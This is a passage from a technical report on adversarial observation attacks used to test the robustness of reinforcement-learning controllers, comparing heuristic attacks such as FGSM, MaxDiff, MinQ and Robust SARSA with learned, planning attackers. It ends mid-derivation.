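# Heuristic and learned attacks as tests of the robustness of reinforcement-learning controllers

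## Why attacks are used to measure a controller's robustness

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Engineers use it to train controllers for robots, vehicles and games, usually in simulation. Testers often attack such a controller to find out how robust it is, meaning how well it keeps working when its inputs are slightly wrong. The attacker falsifies the controller's observations by small amounts while it runs, and the tester measures how much reward the controller loses.

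Attackers differ in how they choose the false observations. A heuristic attack applies a fixed rule at each moment. A learned attack uses a policy that the tester has trained to do as much harm as possible over a whole run. The two kinds of attack can lead to very different conclusions about the same controller's robustness.

### A controller and its return

Walker2d is a simulated two-legged robot that many papers on this subject use as a test case. The simulation advances in short time steps. At each step the robot is in some *state* $s$, a list of 17 numbers for the positions and speeds of its joints and body. The controller receives an *observation*, which is normally the state itself, and outputs an *action* $a$, which specifies how hard to turn each joint. The simulator then computes the next state and a *reward*, a number that is higher when the robot moves forward and stays upright.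 An *episode* ends when the robot falls or time runs out.

The controller's rule for turning observations into actions is its *policy*, written $\pi(a|s)$: the probability of taking action $a$ on observing $s$. In the work discussed here a neural network computes it. The total reward over an episode is the *return*, and training consists of adjusting the network's weights until the average return is high. Theoretical papers usually count later rewards for less, and define the quantity to maximise as

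$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Experimental tables mostly give plain totals. The mathematical model underneath is a Markov decision process, which assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the robot got there.

A bad action may not reduce the reward immediately. A robot that takes a slightly unbalanced stride still earns its reward for forward motion, then falls a dozen steps later. Many training methods therefore train a second network, a *critic*, to estimate future return. Some critics estimate it from a state alone (the value function, $V(s)$), others from a state and an action (the action-value function, $Q(s,a)$). An attacker who has a critic can also use it to find the action with the lowest estimated return.

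### Falsifying what the controller observes

After training, the tester freezes the policy, and the frozen controller becomes the *victim*. The attacker intercepts each state $s$ from the simulator and gives the victim a false observation $h(s)$ instead. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gave this setting the form that most later papers use. At each step, the victim draws its action from $\pi(\cdot|h(s))$, and the simulator applies that action to the true state $s$, so the attack can affect the robot only through the victim's actions. The paper gives the example of a car that plans its route from a GPS reading. A small error in the reading does not move the car, but it can make a route that runs into a wall look clear.

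There has to be a limit, or the attacker could show the victim anything at all and the test would be trivial. The usual limit applies to each coordinate separately:

$$|h(s)_i - s_i| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for every coordinate } i \text{ and every state } s.$$

$\varepsilon$ is the *perturbation budget*. A common choice for Walker2d is 0.05, which lets the attacker change all 17 readings at once, each by up to 0.05, and change them differently at every step. The budget is part of the *threat model*, which specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, how often and with what knowledge. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) uses $H_\varepsilon$ for the set of all functions $h$ that stay within the budget.

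They also describe a helpful way to think about what such an attack can do. Feeding the victim false observations has the same effect as swapping its policy for a different one,

$$\pi_h(\cdot|s)=\pi(\cdot|h(s)).$$

So the attacker can only make the robot take actions that its policy would choose for some reading within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. This gives the attacker little influence if the policy's output barely changes over that small range, but if the output changes sharply, a tiny error in a measured knee angle can produce a quite different stride.

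Attacks are a useful test even when no one expects sabotage, because real sensors are noisy. Zhang and colleagues treat the attacker partly as a stand-in for the worst measurement error that could occur.

To test a controller's robustness, researchers train a policy, insert an attack between the environment and the policy, run episodes at several attack budgets and with several random seeds, and compare the returns. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) present a software library for this procedure in *RoAd-RL*. They add that most studies still use their own code, budgets and metrics, which makes claims of robustness hard to compare.

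An attacker can alter the controller's observations, alter its actions on their way to the motors, or change the physics, for example by pushing the robot or shifting its mass or friction. Attacks on actions and physics pose a different problem from attacks on observations, because they change the true state in ways the victim did not choose. Liu, Lee and Sarkar (2024), in *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms*, tested attacks on both observations and actions, and remark that researchers have studied action attacks less and have seldom compared the two. Most comparisons of heuristic and learned attacks concern observations, so the definitions here do too.

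### Worst-case return, and what an attack can prove about it

For a given victim and budget, the *worst-case return* is the lowest average return that any permitted attack can bring about:

$$J_{\text{wc}}(\pi)=\min_{h\in H_\varepsilon} J(\pi_h).$$

In principle one can calculate it. Zhang and colleagues proved in their 2020 paper that the value of each state under the strongest attack satisfies

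$$V(s)=\min_{\tilde s\in B(s)}\;\sum_a \pi(a|\tilde s)\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big],$$

where $B(s)$ is the set of permitted false observations around $s$, $p$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$, and $R$ is the reward. In words: for each false reading the attacker could show, work out which actions the victim would take, where they would lead, and what reward would follow if the attack went on from there. Then take the lowest result. Going through all the states again and again in this way brings the values to the right answer from any starting guess. The proof also shows that an attacker gains nothing by randomising, since some deterministic rule is always among the strongest attacks.

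This works in a small enough world. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) built a grid of squares with one target, worth +1, and several traps, worth −1 each. Without an attack, the controller went to the target. The attacker could report the controller's position as one of the neighbouring squares, and the strongest attack sent the controller into a trap repeatedly, so its losses grew without limit. The controller used a table of actions and no neural network, so its weakness came from the policy itself rather than from the well-known oddities of neural networks.

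For Walker2d nobody can carry out the exact calculation. The states form a continuum in 17 dimensions, each has infinitely many permitted false readings around it, and an attacker often has no formula for $p$. Testers do the next best thing. They choose a particular attack $h$, run it, and record the return. What that number says about the worst case follows from the definition of a minimum:

$$J(\pi_h)\;\ge\;J_{\text{wc}}(\pi)\qquad\text{for every } h\in H_\varepsilon.$$

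The comparison between heuristic and learned attacks depends on this inequality, which means that an attack gives an upper bound on the worst-case return but never a lower bound. A collapse in return proves that the controller is at least that fragile. If the return stays high, the tester learns only that this attack fails, and some other function in $H_\varepsilon$ may still succeed. Finding a lower bound requires another method, such as mathematically bounding the network's output.

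Different attacks can give very different upper bounds on a controller's worst-case return, as results from Sun and colleagues show. Their Walker controller had an average return of 4,472 without attack. Random noise within a budget of 0.05 reduced this to 3,007, so a tester who tried only random noise would report that the robot keeps two thirds of its performance. The strongest attack they tried with the same budget reduced the return to 804, less than a fifth of the original. The worst-case return is therefore about 804 or lower, but we can't tell from the experiment how much lower. They also attacked a controller that plays the Atari game Freeway. One attack left its score at 34, the same as without attack, while another cut it to 9, so testing with only the first would have suggested that the controller was perfectly robust.

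The inequality holds for true averages, but an experiment measures the average of a finite number of episodes. By chance, that average can be too low, even below the worst-case return. The error is usually modest. For example, the Walker figure for random noise comes from 50 episodes with a standard deviation of 1,200, so its standard error is about 170. An error of that size could easily explain a gap of 200 between two attacks, but not a gap of 2,200.

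Robustness has to be measured under attack, because a controller that earns a higher return without attack can earn a lower one under attack. Zhang and colleagues (2020) give a toy example with three states in which the best policy without attack earns nothing under attack, while a random policy is unaffected and still earns something. The same reversal occurs in realistic tests. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) compares two versions of a Walker2d controller, one of them trained with an extra penalty for changing its output when the input changes slightly. Without attack, the version trained without the penalty earned 6,403 and the other earned 4,800. Under the most damaging of three families of attack, the return of the version without the penalty fell to 185, while that of the other fell only to 4,444.

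Weak attacks can also distort rankings of controllers, because there is no reason to expect an attack to overstate every controller's worst-case return by the same amount. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found that the training settings that produce the strongest attacker against one controller often produce a poor one against another. A controller can therefore rank first only because the attacks in the test worked better against its rivals. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for controllers that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, cites earlier work that found the same problem in image classifiers, where the apparent robustness of defences depended heavily on how people tested it.

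The worst case may also be the wrong thing to measure. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* that a real attacker must first get past protected sensors, which limits how often and how strongly it can attack, and that the strongest attack is difficult to learn even in the laboratory. They add that controllers built for the worst case tend to give up performance when the attack is mild or absent. This is a good argument about which controller to deploy, but a weaker one against worst-case testing, because a tester who expects a weaker attacker can write a narrower threat model. The inequality then applies to the minimum over that smaller set of attacks.

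### What counts as "heuristic"

The word "heuristic" has no settled meaning in this literature. Liu, Lee and Sarkar use it for attacks that need no access to the victim's network and add noise in a simple pattern, such as always against the sign of each reading. They contrast these with white-box attacks, which use the network's gradients to find the small change of input that most disturbs the output. Sun and colleagues call an attack heuristic, or "myopic", if it works out each false observation separately and does not plan ahead, and several of the attacks they class this way use gradients. A standard one-step gradient attack is therefore heuristic by Sun and colleagues' definition but not by Liu, Lee and Sarkar's.

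Robust SARSA (RS) is the hardest attack to classify as heuristic or learned. The attacker first trains a critic for the victim, then at every step looks for the false observation that steers the victim towards the action this critic rates lowest. Sun and colleagues call RS heuristic, as do Liu and colleagues in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, where RS and random noise are the "two heuristic attacks". Andam and colleagues, in their paper on regularization, list it among "learned attacks", alongside SA-RL and PA-AD, because the tester must train something before the attack can start. Both labels are reasonable, since RS does need training, but that training produces only an estimate of future return, and the attacker does not learn how to coordinate its false observations over an episode.

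Whether RS is classed as learned or heuristic affects what a result means. The claim that a controller withstood learned attacks is much weaker if RS was the only learned attack tested, and whether learned attacks beat heuristic ones can depend on which group includes RS.

From here on, a *heuristic attack* follows a fixed rule at each step, with or without gradients, and has not been trained to lower the return of the whole episode. A *learned attack* has its own policy, trained to minimise the victim's return, usually by reinforcement learning. The report always refers to Robust SARSA by name.

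## Heuristic attacks and why they became the usual baselines

At every time step, a heuristic attack searches the readings within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, picks the one that seems most harmful by some simple measure, and shows it to the victim. Heuristic attacks differ mainly in their measure of harm, which depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim can only add noise. An attacker who has the weights of the victim's network can calculate how the victim will respond to a false reading, and one who also has a critic can estimate how much return the victim would lose by responding that way.

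### Random noise and MinBest

The simplest attack adds an independent random error to each coordinate:

$$h(s)_i=s_i+\delta_i,\qquad \delta_i\sim \text{Uniform}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon).$$

A random-noise attack needs no access to the victim controller and almost no computation. It is also weak, because the errors push the controller's output in different directions and largely cancel out.

An attacker who has the network's weights can make the errors add up instead. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, did this to controllers that played Atari games from screen images, using a method that one of them, Ian Goodfellow, had earlier helped to develop for fooling image classifiers. Their attack, which Sun and colleagues call MinBest, makes the victim's preferred action as unlikely as possible:

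$$\min_{\tilde s\in B(s)}\pi(a^+|\tilde s),\qquad a^+=\arg\max_a \pi(a|s).$$

At each step the attacker feeds the true state through the victim's network, notes the preferred action $a^+$, and computes the gradient of the loss $J=-\log \pi(a^+|s)$ with respect to the input. The gradient shows, for each coordinate, whether raising or lowering it would make $a^+$ less likely. The attacker then moves every coordinate by the full budget in the harmful direction:

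$$\tilde s=s+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_s J).$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) requires only one gradient calculation. It moves each coordinate by exactly $\varepsilon$, so the result is already within the budget.

The rule is exact if the network's output is a linear function of its input, $w^\top s$. The output then shifts by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, the largest shift that any permitted change can cause. If all $d$ weights have the same magnitude, this is $\sqrt{3d}$ times the standard deviation of the shift caused by random noise. The factor is about 7 for Walker2d's 17 readings, but about 290 for the 28,224 pixels (four frames of 84 by 84) the Atari controllers received. Random noise is therefore an especially poor test of a controller that works from images.

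Real networks are only roughly linear, and only over short distances, so testers often take several smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Zhang and colleagues attacked their Atari controllers in this way, with $K=10$ steps:

$$s^{k+1}=s^k+\frac{\varepsilon}{K}\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{s^k} J\big),\qquad k=0,\dots,K-1.$$

The general method is projected gradient descent (PGD). "Projected" means that the attacker moves any coordinate that leaves the permitted box back to the nearest edge. With $K$ steps of size $\varepsilon/K$, no coordinate can leave the box, and a coordinate reaches the edge only if its gradient has the same sign at every step.

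MinBest needs a finite list of actions, so it does not fit Walker2d, where each joint can turn with any force up to a limit. It also assumes that the victim's preferred action is a good one and that any other action would serve the attacker's purpose.

### MaxDiff

For controllers with continuous actions, Zhang and colleagues designed an attack that also needs only the policy's weights. MaxDiff, which they call the maximal action difference (MAD) attack, looks for the reading that changes the victim's output the most:

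$$\max_{\tilde s\in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|\tilde s)\big).$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Many robot controllers output a mean action $\mu(s)$ and add Gaussian noise with a fixed covariance $\Sigma$. For these the objective becomes, apart from a factor of one half,

$$\big(\mu(s)-\mu(\tilde s)\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(s)-\mu(\tilde s)\big),$$

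which is the squared change in the mean action, with more weight on the joints that the policy controls most precisely.

Ordinary gradient steps cannot start this search because the gradient is zero at $\tilde s=s$, where the divergence takes its minimum value of zero. The attacker therefore uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step adds random noise to the gradient, moves each coordinate a small amount according to the sign of the sum, and clips the result to the permitted box. Ten steps were enough when Zhang and colleagues used this technique to train more robust controllers.

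They justify MaxDiff with a theorem about how much value the strongest attack can take from a victim:

$$\max_s\big[V_\pi(s)-V_{\text{wc}}(s)\big]\le \alpha\,\max_s\max_{\tilde s\in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\tilde s)\big),\quad \alpha=2\Big[1+\tfrac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|R|.$$

Here $V_{\text{wc}}$ is the value under the strongest attack, and $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, another measure of the difference between distributions. An attack that hardly changes a controller's output cannot lower its value much, so an attacker has reason to look for large changes. But the theorem does not imply that a large change will do harm. For example, a robot may swing a raised foot quite differently and still keep walking.

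The bound is also very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, $\alpha$ is nearly 20,000 times the largest reward, while the discounted return cannot exceed 100 times that reward. The theorem is therefore useful to a tester only when the controller's action probabilities change by about 0.01 or less.

### MinQ and the trouble with critics

An image classifier's answer is right or wrong, but a controller's wrong actions range from harmless to disastrous. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, raised this objection to MinBest: making the best action less likely does not necessarily make the worst one more likely. Their attack, now usually called MinQ, uses a critic to find the worst action. For continuous actions the objective is

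$$\min_{\tilde s\in B(s)} Q\big(s,\pi(\tilde s)\big).$$

The victim chooses its action from the false reading $\tilde s$, but the critic rates that action in the true state $s$, where the robot carries it out. If the set of actions is finite, the attacker maximises the probability that the victim chooses the lowest-rated one.

Pattanaik and colleagues computed one gradient and tried several random distances along it. For each candidate reading, they worked out which action the victim would take, and they kept the candidate whose action the critic rated lowest. They also tried a cruder search that used no gradient, drawing random noise in all directions and scoring the candidates in the same way. They tested both on two small control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. The gradient version did more harm than the cruder search, and both did more than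 FGSM or plain gradient descent with as many steps as the searches had samples.

The crude search probably succeeded because these problems are small. The pole's state has four numbers and the car's has two, so a modest number of random samples covers the permitted box well. The same number of samples would cover very little of a 17-dimensional box. Still, the result shows that it helps to check each candidate before using it, which plain gradient descent does not do.

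Zhang and colleagues later found a mistake in the attack's gradient. Pattanaik and colleagues differentiated $Q(\tilde s,\pi(\tilde s))$, which gives two terms:

$$\nabla_{\tilde s}\,Q(\tilde s,\pi(\tilde s))=\frac{\partial Q}{\partial \tilde s}+\frac{\partial Q}{\partial \pi}\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial \tilde s}.$$

The first term points towards states in which it would be bad to be. But a false reading does not put the robot in another state, so only the second term is relevant. The corrected attack keeps the true state $s^0$ fixed inside the critic,

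$$s^{k+1}=\mathrm{proj}_{B(s^0)}\Big[s^k-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{s^k}Q(s^0,\pi(s^k))\big)\Big],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, and Zhang and colleagues report that it works better.

Even the corrected attack depends on the accuracy of its critic. Pattanaik and colleagues assume that the victim's own critic is close to correct, and acknowledge that nobody has proved this for neural networks in general. There is reason to doubt the assumption, because a critic is trained mostly on actions that the policy was inclined to take, which makes its ratings less reliable for the unusual actions that an attacker wants to provoke. A finished controller also runs without its critic, so the attacker may not have one. Many controllers come from training methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), whose critic estimates only $V(s)$ and cannot rate actions.

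An attacker can use $V$ alone and show the victim the reading with the lowest value, but this repeats the mistake of treating the false state as if the robot were in it. Zhang and colleagues tried this attack on a controller for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, that they had trained to resist attacks. It did less damage than random noise: the average return was 3,665 under the attack, 3,523 without any attack, and 3,080 under random noise.

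### Robust SARSA

Robust SARSA uses the same search as the corrected MinQ attack but replaces the victim's critic with one that the attacker trains for the purpose. SARSA is a standard method for learning the action values of a fixed policy. The attacker runs the frozen victim without interference and records each state, action, reward, next state and next action, the sequence that gives the method its name. A new network $Q$ then learns to minimise

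$$L=\sum_i\big[r_i+\gamma Q(s'_i,a'_i)-Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2+\lambda\sum_i\max_{\hat a\in B(a_i)}\big(Q(s_i,\hat a)-Q(s_i,a_i)\big)^2.$$

The first sum makes the ratings consistent over time, so an action's value should equal its reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The second sum penalises the critic if its rating changes sharply when the action changes slightly, for instance by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. This penalty matters because the critic is itself a neural network with weak spots. An attacker who follows its gradient may arrive at an action that the critic rates as disastrous but that does the robot no harm.

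To train the critic, Zhang and colleagues gradually widen the range of action changes from zero. They cannot compute the maximum in the second sum exactly, so they minimise an upper bound on it.

They also compared critics trained with and without the penalty. In the 25 comparisons in their appendix, the penalty strengthened the attack in 19, weakened it in 5 and made no difference in one. The largest effect was on a controller that balances an inverted pendulum. Its return stayed at the maximum of 1,000 under the attack without the penalty and fell to 92 with it. Against an ordinary controller for Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, the penalty weakened the attack, leaving a return of 1,036 instead of 716. A tester who tries only one version may therefore miss the stronger one.

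Robust SARSA also requires more tuning than one might expect from the formula. Zhang and colleagues trained critics with several values of $\lambda$ for their victims and kept the critic that led to the lowest return. They also tried several weights for a hybrid attack, which minimises a weighted sum of the Robust SARSA and MaxDiff objectives, and reported the best result.

Neither MinQ's critic nor Robust SARSA's accounts for the attack continuing. Both learn from episodes in which the victim receives accurate readings, so they estimate the return the victim would collect if it made one mistake now and had accurate readings from then on. A robot may recover from a stumble under those conditions but fall if the next reading is also false. Sun and colleagues similarly point out that which action is "worst" depends on the policy the victim will follow afterwards, and that the attacker usually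 has values only for the victim's policy without an attack.

### Choosing when to attack

The attacks described so far falsify every reading. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, pointed out that much of this is wasted effort. In the game Pong, for example, it hardly matters which way the paddle moves while the ball is far away. They considered an attacker who wants to avoid detection and may therefore interfere at only a few of the $L$ steps in an episode. There are $2^L$ ways to choose the steps, too many to search, so they proposed a rule. Attack at step $t$ only if

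$$c(s_t)=\max_a\pi(a|s_t)-\min_a\pi(a|s_t)\ \ge\ \beta.$$

A large gap $c$ between the most and least likely actions means that the victim has a strong preference, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign that the choice matters. The threshold $\beta$ determines how often the attacker strikes. Some of the victims were deep Q-networks (DQNs), which rate every action and take the highest-rated one, so Lin and colleagues first turned these ratings into probabilities. At the chosen steps, the attacker looks for a small change to the image that makes the victim take its least preferred action.

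In five Atari games, attacking at about a quarter of the steps reduced the return as much as attacking at every step. Needing fewer attacks is a large advantage if the threat model limits their number. If it allows an attack at every step, a timing rule cannot lower the worst-case return, because the strongest attack can already leave a reading unchanged whenever that helps.

The rule depends on the victim being uncertain when little is at stake. If a policy is confident almost everywhere, $c$ is close to 1 whether the ball is near or far, and the timing of the attacks becomes more or less arbitrary. Pattanaik and colleagues describe an alternative by Kos and Song, who attacked only when the critic's estimate of future return was above a threshold, on the theory that the best time to disturb a player is when it is about to win.

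Lin and colleagues also built an attack that steers the victim toward a chosen target screen. It uses a model that predicts future video frames to plan a sequence of actions leading there, then falsifies the images so that the victim takes the first action. It plans again after each action. In three of the five games, it reached targets up to 40 steps away more than 70% of the time. It did less well in the other two, where random enemies made the future harder to predict. Because the target need not be a state with a low return, the attack does not directly estimate the worst case.

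### Why testers keep using these attacks

Huang and colleagues chose FGSM because it needs little computation. They write that such attacks are common in exploratory research even if they succeed somewhat less often. The strongest argument for heuristic attacks is still that they need little computation.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Preparation | Gradient calculations per step | Suitable victims |
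|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Nothing | None | None | Any |
| MinBest | Policy weights | None | One, or one per PGD step | Finite list of actions |
| MaxDiff | Policy weights | None | About ten | Any whose output gives action probabilities or a mean action |
| MinQ | Policy weights and the victim's action-value critic | None | One or more | Those trained with such a critic |
| Robust SARSA | Policy weights and records of the victim's episodes | Training one or more critics | Several | Continuous actions |

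A heuristic attack that computes ten gradients per step needs 10,000 gradient calculations for a 1,000-step episode, which an ordinary computer can finish in seconds on a small network. A learned attack needs a separate training run for each victim. If that training goes badly, the attack is weak and the victim's return stays high, just as it would if the controller were robust.

Heuristic attacks help to catch this error because a learned attack that does less harm than MinBest has not found the worst case. In the Atari tests of Sun and colleagues, for example, the learned attack SA-RL barely affected several controllers that MinBest damaged badly.

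Using the same attacks across papers also lets researchers compare controllers. Sun and colleagues reported results for MaxDiff and Robust SARSA alongside their own attack, at budgets taken from earlier work. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou still included Robust SARSA in their list of attacks in 2026.

But attacks with the same name can differ, so two papers that report results for "MinQ" may have used different attacks. In the original MinQ attack, the budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the attacker tries random distances along an uncorrected gradient. Zhang and colleagues' version limits each coordinate separately and takes repeated steps along the corrected gradient. Robust SARSA results also depend on how many critics the tester trained. The lack of common standards that Mohan, Kriegl and Schön complain of therefore affects heuristic attacks too, even though they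 are simple.

No single heuristic attack is the strongest everywhere, so a tester should also run more than one. When Sun and colleagues compared MinBest, MinQ and MaxDiff, MinBest did the most damage to a DQN playing Pong, MinQ to a DQN playing RoadRunner, and MaxDiff to a different type of controller playing Seaquest. The average return under any attack is an upper bound on the return in the worst case, so the lowest average gives the tightest bound. Zhang and colleagues report it in a separate column.

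### Ordinary disturbances and the worst case

Some researchers defend milder tests with a different argument, that real disturbances are rarely the worst possible. Liu, Deng and colleagues take this as a reason to train controllers for a range of weaker attacks. Simple arithmetic supports the premise. If each of Walker2d's 17 readings has an error of the full size $\varepsilon$ with a random sign, all 17 signs will match the most harmful combination about once in 131,000 steps, and an attack needs many such steps in a row.

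Some successful attacks could hardly occur outside a computer. Huang and colleagues often cut the return by at least half with $\varepsilon=0.001$, with pixel brightness scaled from 0 to 1. An ordinary 8-bit image can only represent steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so a camera that sends such images would round most of the attack away. All but one of the Atari budgets in the main comparison by Sun and colleagues are also smaller than this step.

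The worst case matters in safety-critical uses. Real sensor errors are often not independent. A miscalibrated or ice-covered sensor can give the same wrong reading for hours, and a test that adds fresh random noise at every step will not reveal the effect. Nobody knows in advance which pattern of errors will occur, but the worst-case return covers every pattern within the budget. Rare events also become likely with enough use. A controller that acts 20 times a second takes a million steps in 14 hours, and a fleet of vehicles would take that many in minutes.

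The reply is convincing where a single failure would be very serious, if the budget reflects errors the sensors could really make. But neither side gives a reason to prefer MinBest or MaxDiff. An engineer concerned about ordinary disturbances should test with recorded or simulated sensor errors, and one concerned about the worst case should use the strongest attack available. The errors that MinBest and MaxDiff produce are as contrived as those of a learned attack but are not the most damaging possible. The only case for these two attacks is that they take little computation and serve as a minimum test.

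### How gradient attacks fail

A gradient attack may fail to find the reading that best meets its objective, most simply because it takes too few steps. FGSM takes a single step and treats the network as linear over the whole permitted box, so a controller can resist it merely because its output is nonlinear. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier defence had been tested with only four gradient steps, while they used ten. When they attacked their most robust Atari controllers with 50 steps, the returns did not fall any further, which is good evidence that ten steps were enough for this objective and these controllers.

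More steps do not help if the gradient carries no useful signal. A gradient describes only the area right around one reading, so if the victim's output is flat near the true reading but jumps a short distance away, an attack that starts from the true reading has no direction to follow, and a fragile policy passes the test.

Huang and colleagues met an extreme case of this with DQNs. A tiny change to the image almost never alters which action has the highest rating, so the gradient of the choice is zero nearly everywhere, even though a slightly larger change may switch the action. They therefore attacked a softened copy of the policy, which uses the softmax function to turn the ratings into probabilities, while the victim still took the highest-rated action.

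Softening can also fail. With two actions whose ratings differ by $\Delta$, the preferred one gets probability $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, and the gradient of MinBest's loss with respect to $\Delta$ has magnitude $1/(1+e^{\Delta})$. For $\Delta=20$ this is about two billionths. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient does no harm until the computer rounds it to zero, when the attack no longer changes the input. Large rewards lead to large differences in rating, so the scale of a game's score can determine whether the attack works. Dividing the ratings by a constant, called the temperature, before applying the softmax would avoid this. Both Huang and colleagues and Lin and colleagues left the temperature at 1.

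The returns alone do not show whether an attack failed because the controller is robust or because the gradient was useless. Zhang and colleagues trained two Pong controllers with different versions of their defence, and both kept a perfect score of 21 under the ten-step attack. Mathematical bounds on the network's output proved that no permitted change to the image could have altered any of the first controller's actions in the tested episodes, but they did not prove this for any of the second's. The second controller may be just as robust, since such bounds are often too loose to prove that a robust controller is robust, but its perfect score under attack is much weaker evidence of robustness than a proof.

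A few checks that take little computation can reveal an uninformative gradient. The tester can start the search from random points in the permitted box, or compare the attack with a random search that scores its candidates in the same way. If the random search does more harm, the gradient is misleading. The tester can also use gradients from a different controller trained for the same task. Huang and colleagues found that such gradients generally do less harm than the victim's own, so if they do more, that would suggest the victim's gradient is uninformative. These checks only test how well an attack optimizes its own objective. Sun and colleagues prove that even a perfect solution to MinBest's objective can leave the victim with more return than the strongest attack would.

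## Learned attacks: what planning adds and how they are trained

A task with only two states is enough to show what an attacker gains by planning. In state 1, action A takes the victim to state 2, and action B ends the episode with a reward of 4. In state 2, both actions end the episode: A pays 10 and B pays −10. The victim picks A with probability $p_1=0.8$ in state 1 and $p_2=0.9$ in state 2. State 2 is therefore worth $0.9\times 10-0.1\times 10=8$, and the victim's average return is

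$$0.8\times 8+0.2\times 4=7.2.$$

Suppose the attacker's false readings can shift $p_1$ by at most 0.2 and $p_2$ by at most 0.7. Then $p_1$ can lie anywhere from 0.6 to 1.0 and $p_2$ anywhere from 0.2 to 1.0, and the return is

$$J=p_1(20p_2-10)+4(1-p_1)=4+p_1(20p_2-14).$$

MinBest makes the victim's preferred action less likely. The victim prefers A in both states, so MinBest lowers both $p_1$ and $p_2$ as far as it can. MinQ with the victim's own critic does the same, because the critic gives A a higher value than B in both states (8 versus 4 in state 1, and 10 versus −10 in state 2). An attacker that plans ahead lowers $p_2$ but raises $p_1$.

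| State 1 | State 2 | Return | Attack that does this |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p_1=0.6$ | $p_2=0.2$ | −2 | MinBest and MinQ |
| $p_1=1.0$ | $p_2=0.2$ | −6 | Planning attacker |
| $p_1=0.6$ | $p_2=1.0$ | 7.6 | None of these |
| $p_1=1.0$ | $p_2=1.0$ | 10 | None of these |

The one-step rules go wrong in state 1 because the critic's rating of 8 is the value of state 2 to a victim that will receive accurate readings there. If the attack continues, state 2 is worth $0.2\times 10-0.8\times 10=-6$ to the victim. MinBest and MinQ steer the victim away from state 2, so it takes the safe exit, B, in 40% of episodes instead of 20%.

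If MaxDiff measures change by total variation distance, 0.6 and 1.0 tie in state 1 because they are equally far from 0.8. The result is −2 or −6, depending on how the attacker breaks the tie.

### How general the failure is

Sun and colleagues prove results of this kind for four families of heuristic attack. They call an attack's formulation optimal if, for every task, victim and budget, every solution to its objective is a strongest attack. They show that none of the four families meets this definition by constructing a counterexample for each.

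The result for MinBest is the most damaging, because in their example no solution to its objective is a strongest attack. For MinQ (where they include Robust SARSA), MaxDiff, and a rule they call MaxWorst, which makes the worst action as likely as possible, they claim only that some solutions are not strongest attacks. Sometimes this happens because several solutions tie under the attack's objective. Suppose a victim chooses among three actions with different rewards, and the attacker can move a fixed amount of probability onto the worst one. MaxWorst does not specify whether to take that probability from the best action or the middle one, and taking it from the middle one does less harm. A sensible tie-breaking rule would fix this, but it would not help MinQ in the two-state task, where MinQ's only solution is not a strongest attack.

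These theorems don't show how often the failure matters. Even in the two-state task, the same heuristic can find the worst case at a small budget and miss it badly at a larger one. Raising $p_1$ lowers the return only if $20p_2-14$ is negative, which requires the attacker to bring $p_2$ below 0.7. With a maximum shift of 0.1 in state 2, the attacker can only get $p_2$ down to 0.8. MinBest then leaves a return of 5.2, whereas raising $p_1$ to 1.0 would leave 6, so MinBest and MinQ are the strongest attacks available at that budget.

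With an accurate critic, MinQ picks the wrong action only when future attacks change which action does the most harm now. This cannot happen in single-step episodes. It seems likely in a task like walking, but no theorem establishes how common it is in Walker2d.

### The attacker's own learning problem

MinQ's weakness in the two-state task comes from its critic, not its one-step search. An attacker can keep the search and train a new critic on episodes in which the attack is running. The new critic's values in state 1 are −6 for A and 4 for B. With this critic, MinQ raises $p_1$ to 1.0 and lowers the return to −6. Retraining the critic again changes nothing, because the attack is already the strongest one.

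Policy iteration is a standard reinforcement-learning method that alternates between estimating the values under the current behaviour and using those values to improve the behaviour. Robust SARSA carries out only the first round, with a critic trained on undisturbed episodes. A learned attack repeats both steps until the values reflect a future in which the attacker is still active.

Zhang and colleagues, in their 2021 paper, use a lemma that makes the connection exact. Imagine the victim and the simulator together in a closed box. The attacker sees a state $s$ and puts a false reading $\hat s$ into the box, which returns a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. For the attacker this is an ordinary Markov decision process, with transition probabilities

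$$\hat p(s'|s,\hat s)=\sum_a \pi(a|\hat s)\,p(s'|s,a)$$

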